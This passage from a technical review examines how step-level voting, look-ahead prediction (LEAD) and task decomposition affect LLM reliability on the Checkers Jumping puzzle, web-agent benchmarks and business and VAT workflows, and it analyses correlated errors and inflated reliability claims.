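*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same approach to another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where it stopped working within a few hundred moves. The board is a row of $2n+1$ cells, with $n$ red checkers on the left, $n$ blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The two colours must swap places by sliding and jumping forwards, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. As with the Towers of Hanoi, the prompt explained the best strategy, and the model made one move per call and wrote down the new board.

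The table gives the share of runs that solved the whole puzzle, out of 50 per setting. The vote continued until one answer led by three votes, as in MAKER but without discarding suspicious replies. The last column shows the results for Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD.

| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | One sample per step | Vote at each step | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
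| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

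Voting helped greatly in some rows. Qwen always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers per colour when each step was decided by a vote, and never solved it when each step used one sample. Occasional random errors would produce almost this pattern. If a sample were right 95% of the time at every step, a run without voting would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts, and a run with voting would succeed 97% of the time.

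The GPT-5.2 results rule out length as the main obstacle. With voting, the model almost always completed a 288-move task, but it usually failed a 195-move task and never completed a 255-move task. Pushkin and Abbé sampled each step separately and found error rates near zero at most steps but above one half at a few. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at any step.

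A vote can still succeed when the error rate is above one half if the wrong answers differ from one another. In Checkers Jumping, the wrong answers are mostly the same. On the most difficult steps, o4-mini tended to leave out one red checker when copying a long row of them, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. These steps are hard in the same sense as the hard questions described earlier.

Suppose a chain contains one step where a sample is right 40% of the time, the wrong samples all give the same answer, and every other step is perfect. With a single sample per step, the chain succeeds 40% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by three votes lowers this to 23%, and requiring a lead of five lowers it to 12%. With two such steps, the success rate at a lead of three is 5%. In a chain where errors are final, one hard step can make the whole task fail, whereas a wrong answer on a test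 of separate questions loses only one mark.

With enough votes per step, only the hard steps still go wrong. The error rate per step therefore falls to the share of steps that are hard, but this smaller rate still compounds over a long task. If one step in 1,000 is hard, a task of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no hard steps, however many votes each step gets.

Pushkin and Abbé also asked o4-mini either to choose the move or to carry out a given move, with 32 votes per step in each case. Accuracy on the full step was close to accuracy on carrying out a given move, so the main problem was carrying out the move rather than knowing the strategy. They suspect, but have not tested, that numbering the checkers or the cells would prevent many of these errors, which more votes cannot fix. Their reason is that the disks in the Towers of Hanoi have numbers and the model copies them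 well.

### Looking several steps ahead

Isolating each step protects it from earlier confusion, but it also removes context that could help. LEAD restores some of that context. At each step, it first draws as many one-step samples as there are checkers per colour. If they all agree, it accepts the answer. Otherwise, it asks the model to predict eight steps at once, both from the current position and from the previous one. It keeps a prediction from the previous position only if its first step matches the move already made. Each remaining prediction counts as one vote on the current step, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

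With 15 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2's accuracy on its hardest step depended on where the prediction started. Eight-step predictions that started at the hard step got it right 50% of the time, compared with 74% for those that started one step earlier and 100% for those that started two or three steps earlier. Of the predictions that started one step earlier, 74% also got their first step right, and these were apparently the same ones that got the hard step right. LEAD discards the predictions whose first step was wrong, so nearly all of those left should be right about the hard step. If half the votes came from these and half from predictions that started at the hard step, about 75% of the votes would be right, and requiring a lead of three votes would then settle the step correctly about 96% of the time.

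Combining predictions from different starting points contributed most to the results. With 13 checkers, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with the full method, 28% without looking ahead, and 0% with predictions from the current position alone. Discarding inconsistent predictions raised the score from 52% to 76% with 13 checkers but lowered it with 12.

LEAD's first stage, like other rules that trust agreement, can fail when the samples agree on a wrong answer. With 17 checkers for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen, the one-step samples often all agreed on a wrong board, so the method never reached the second stage. Pushkin and Abbé avoided this by using 70 one-step samples instead of 17 or 16, which made it much less likely that every sample would be wrong. For GPT-5.2 this took about 43.5 million tokens per solution, 21 times as many as the ordinary vote, compared with roughly four to six times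 as many in the other settings for o4-mini and GPT-5.2.

Different models also had different hard steps. Pushkin and Abbé compared where several models made errors with 13 checkers, and the differences between models were much larger than the random variation within one. They suggest using several models but didn't test this. If three models are reliable on most steps and no two share a hard step, a vote among them is right at every step, even though each would fail alone. Given the evidence on shared errors in earlier sections, it is optimistic to assume that models don't share hard steps on knowledge questions. The assumption may be reasonable for copying mistakes, which seem to depend on how a particular model handles long rows of identical symbols.

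### Voting on web actions

Both puzzles have clearly defined steps and answers that code can compare. On the web, an agent often has several reasonable next actions, and the same action can take many forms. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested step-level voting on web tasks with GPT-OSS-120B. At each step, the researchers sampled up to 20 candidate actions, such as clicking a link or typing into a search box, and carried out the most common one. They used two benchmarks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks with automatic checks. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on real websites, which took 17.4 steps on average, and a language model graded the results.

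| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

On WebArena-Lite, voting gained about four points and then levelled off. On Online-Mind2Web, success fell each time the number of candidates increased. With 20 candidates, the agent used about 21 times as many tokens as with a single sample and completed a third fewer tasks. Those results come from one run, but the 7.5-point fall is a little over two standard errors, and chance is unlikely to explain the steady decline.

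Lee and colleagues think the likely cause is vote splitting, as with the equivalent commands in the earlier example of listing files. Suppose 60% of samples would search for the right product, split evenly among three wordings, and 30% would click the same irrelevant link. A single random sample makes a good choice 60% of the time, but in a large vote the link wins almost every time. Adding samples therefore makes the result worse, even though most of them are good. At the step where MAKER struggled, vote splitting had the opposite effect, because the split votes were for a wrong move.

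But Lee and colleagues were already merging equivalent actions. They used a language model to group candidates that typed, searched for or reported the same thing in different words. The model compared only actions of the same type on the same part of the page, and kept them separate when in doubt. Searching for a product and opening the menu that leads to it would still count as rival actions. Some vote splitting therefore remained, but the study doesn't measure how much.

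A separate test on GoBrowse, a set of shorter web tasks, suggests that merging solves only part of the problem. Without merging, success was 83.3% with either one or eight candidates, 81.8% with 16 and 80.1% with 32. Merging raised success by 1.2 points with eight candidates, to 84.5%, and by 0.3 points with 16, to 82.1%, which was still lower than with one candidate. Hard steps are another plausible cause of the decline, since an agent's most common action on an unfamiliar page may be a poor one.

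Having a model choose among the candidates worked better than taking a vote. With five candidates per step on Online-Mind2Web, voting succeeded on 20.2% of tasks. Success rose to 27.4% when the same model read the candidates and picked one, and to 30.7% when it picked ten times and a vote was taken among the picks. The candidates must therefore often have included a good action when the vote chose a bad one. On WebArena-Lite, the corresponding figures were 42.4%, 42.8% and 44.6%.

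The selecting model also made mistakes when most candidates already agreed. In one task, nine of ten candidates correctly chose to scroll down a shop's list of categories to find meat substitutes, but the selector clicked "Pantry Staples" and the task failed. Tasks on which it never overruled a strong majority succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the others. Part of this difference may be because harder tasks take more steps, which gives the selector more chances to overrule a majority.

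Lee and colleagues therefore used the selector only when the votes were divided, and otherwise followed the majority. With five candidates, this method scored 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web, and used slightly fewer tokens than always using the selector. They chose the best cut-off for counting a vote as divided on the same tasks, which inflates these scores. The average over all cut-offs on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%. The result was similar with Qwen3.5-122B, where voting over five candidates did not raise the score above 34.5% but the combined method reached 40.6%.

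Votes were more divided on web tasks than on the Towers of Hanoi, where the first three votes settled almost every step. On WebArena-Lite, all ten candidates agreed at about 40% of steps, and the votes were widely spread at about half. Sampling until one action has a clear lead would take many more samples on those steps, and it would still depend on the most common action being a good one.

### Voting and decomposition in practical work

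Evidence from practical work is still scarce. A year after the Hanoi run, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites it as the example of decomposition with voting, and adds that a simple fixed workflow can be the better choice.

Patel and colleagues at the software company Lyzr report much stronger results from business use. Their system splits a task into small actions, gives each action to several different models, groups similar outputs and takes a vote. If the first votes disagree, it uses up to 13 models. They applied the system to financial documents, customer support requests and contracts. They report 3.4 errors per million actions, which they describe as 14,700 times more reliable than a single agent, at 80% lower cost.

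The figure of 14,700 equals the assumed error rate of one model, 5%, divided by a well-known manufacturing target of 3.4 errors per million. Confirming such a low rate by observation would require checking almost 900,000 actions without finding an error. The calculation behind the rate assumes that the models err independently, that each is right more than half the time on every action, and that wrong models rarely choose the same answer. Earlier sections give many cases where these assumptions fail for different models. If all the models were wrong on the same one action in every 1,000, there would be at least 1,000 errors per million actions, about 300 times the target.

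Some evidence also suggests that the smallest possible steps are not always best. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided the same tax decision among different numbers of agents, without voting. Each case required classifying the goods or services, finding the country whose rules apply, looking up the rate, checking for exemptions and deciding whether the seller or the customer owes the tax. On 40 invented cases with five runs each, a single agent was right 72% of the time, two intermediate divisions 83% and the finest division 77%. The single agent's first error was most often in choosing the country, while the finest division's was most often in the last decision, which combines all the others.

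The six-point difference between the intermediate and finest divisions was too small to meet the standard Santos had set in advance, so it is only a hint. Santos also inserted one false record, in the correct format, among the intermediate results. This lowered accuracy under every division, and most under the finest. MAKER's length and format checks would not catch such a record. A vote at the next step would not reliably catch it either, because every sample would start from the same false information.
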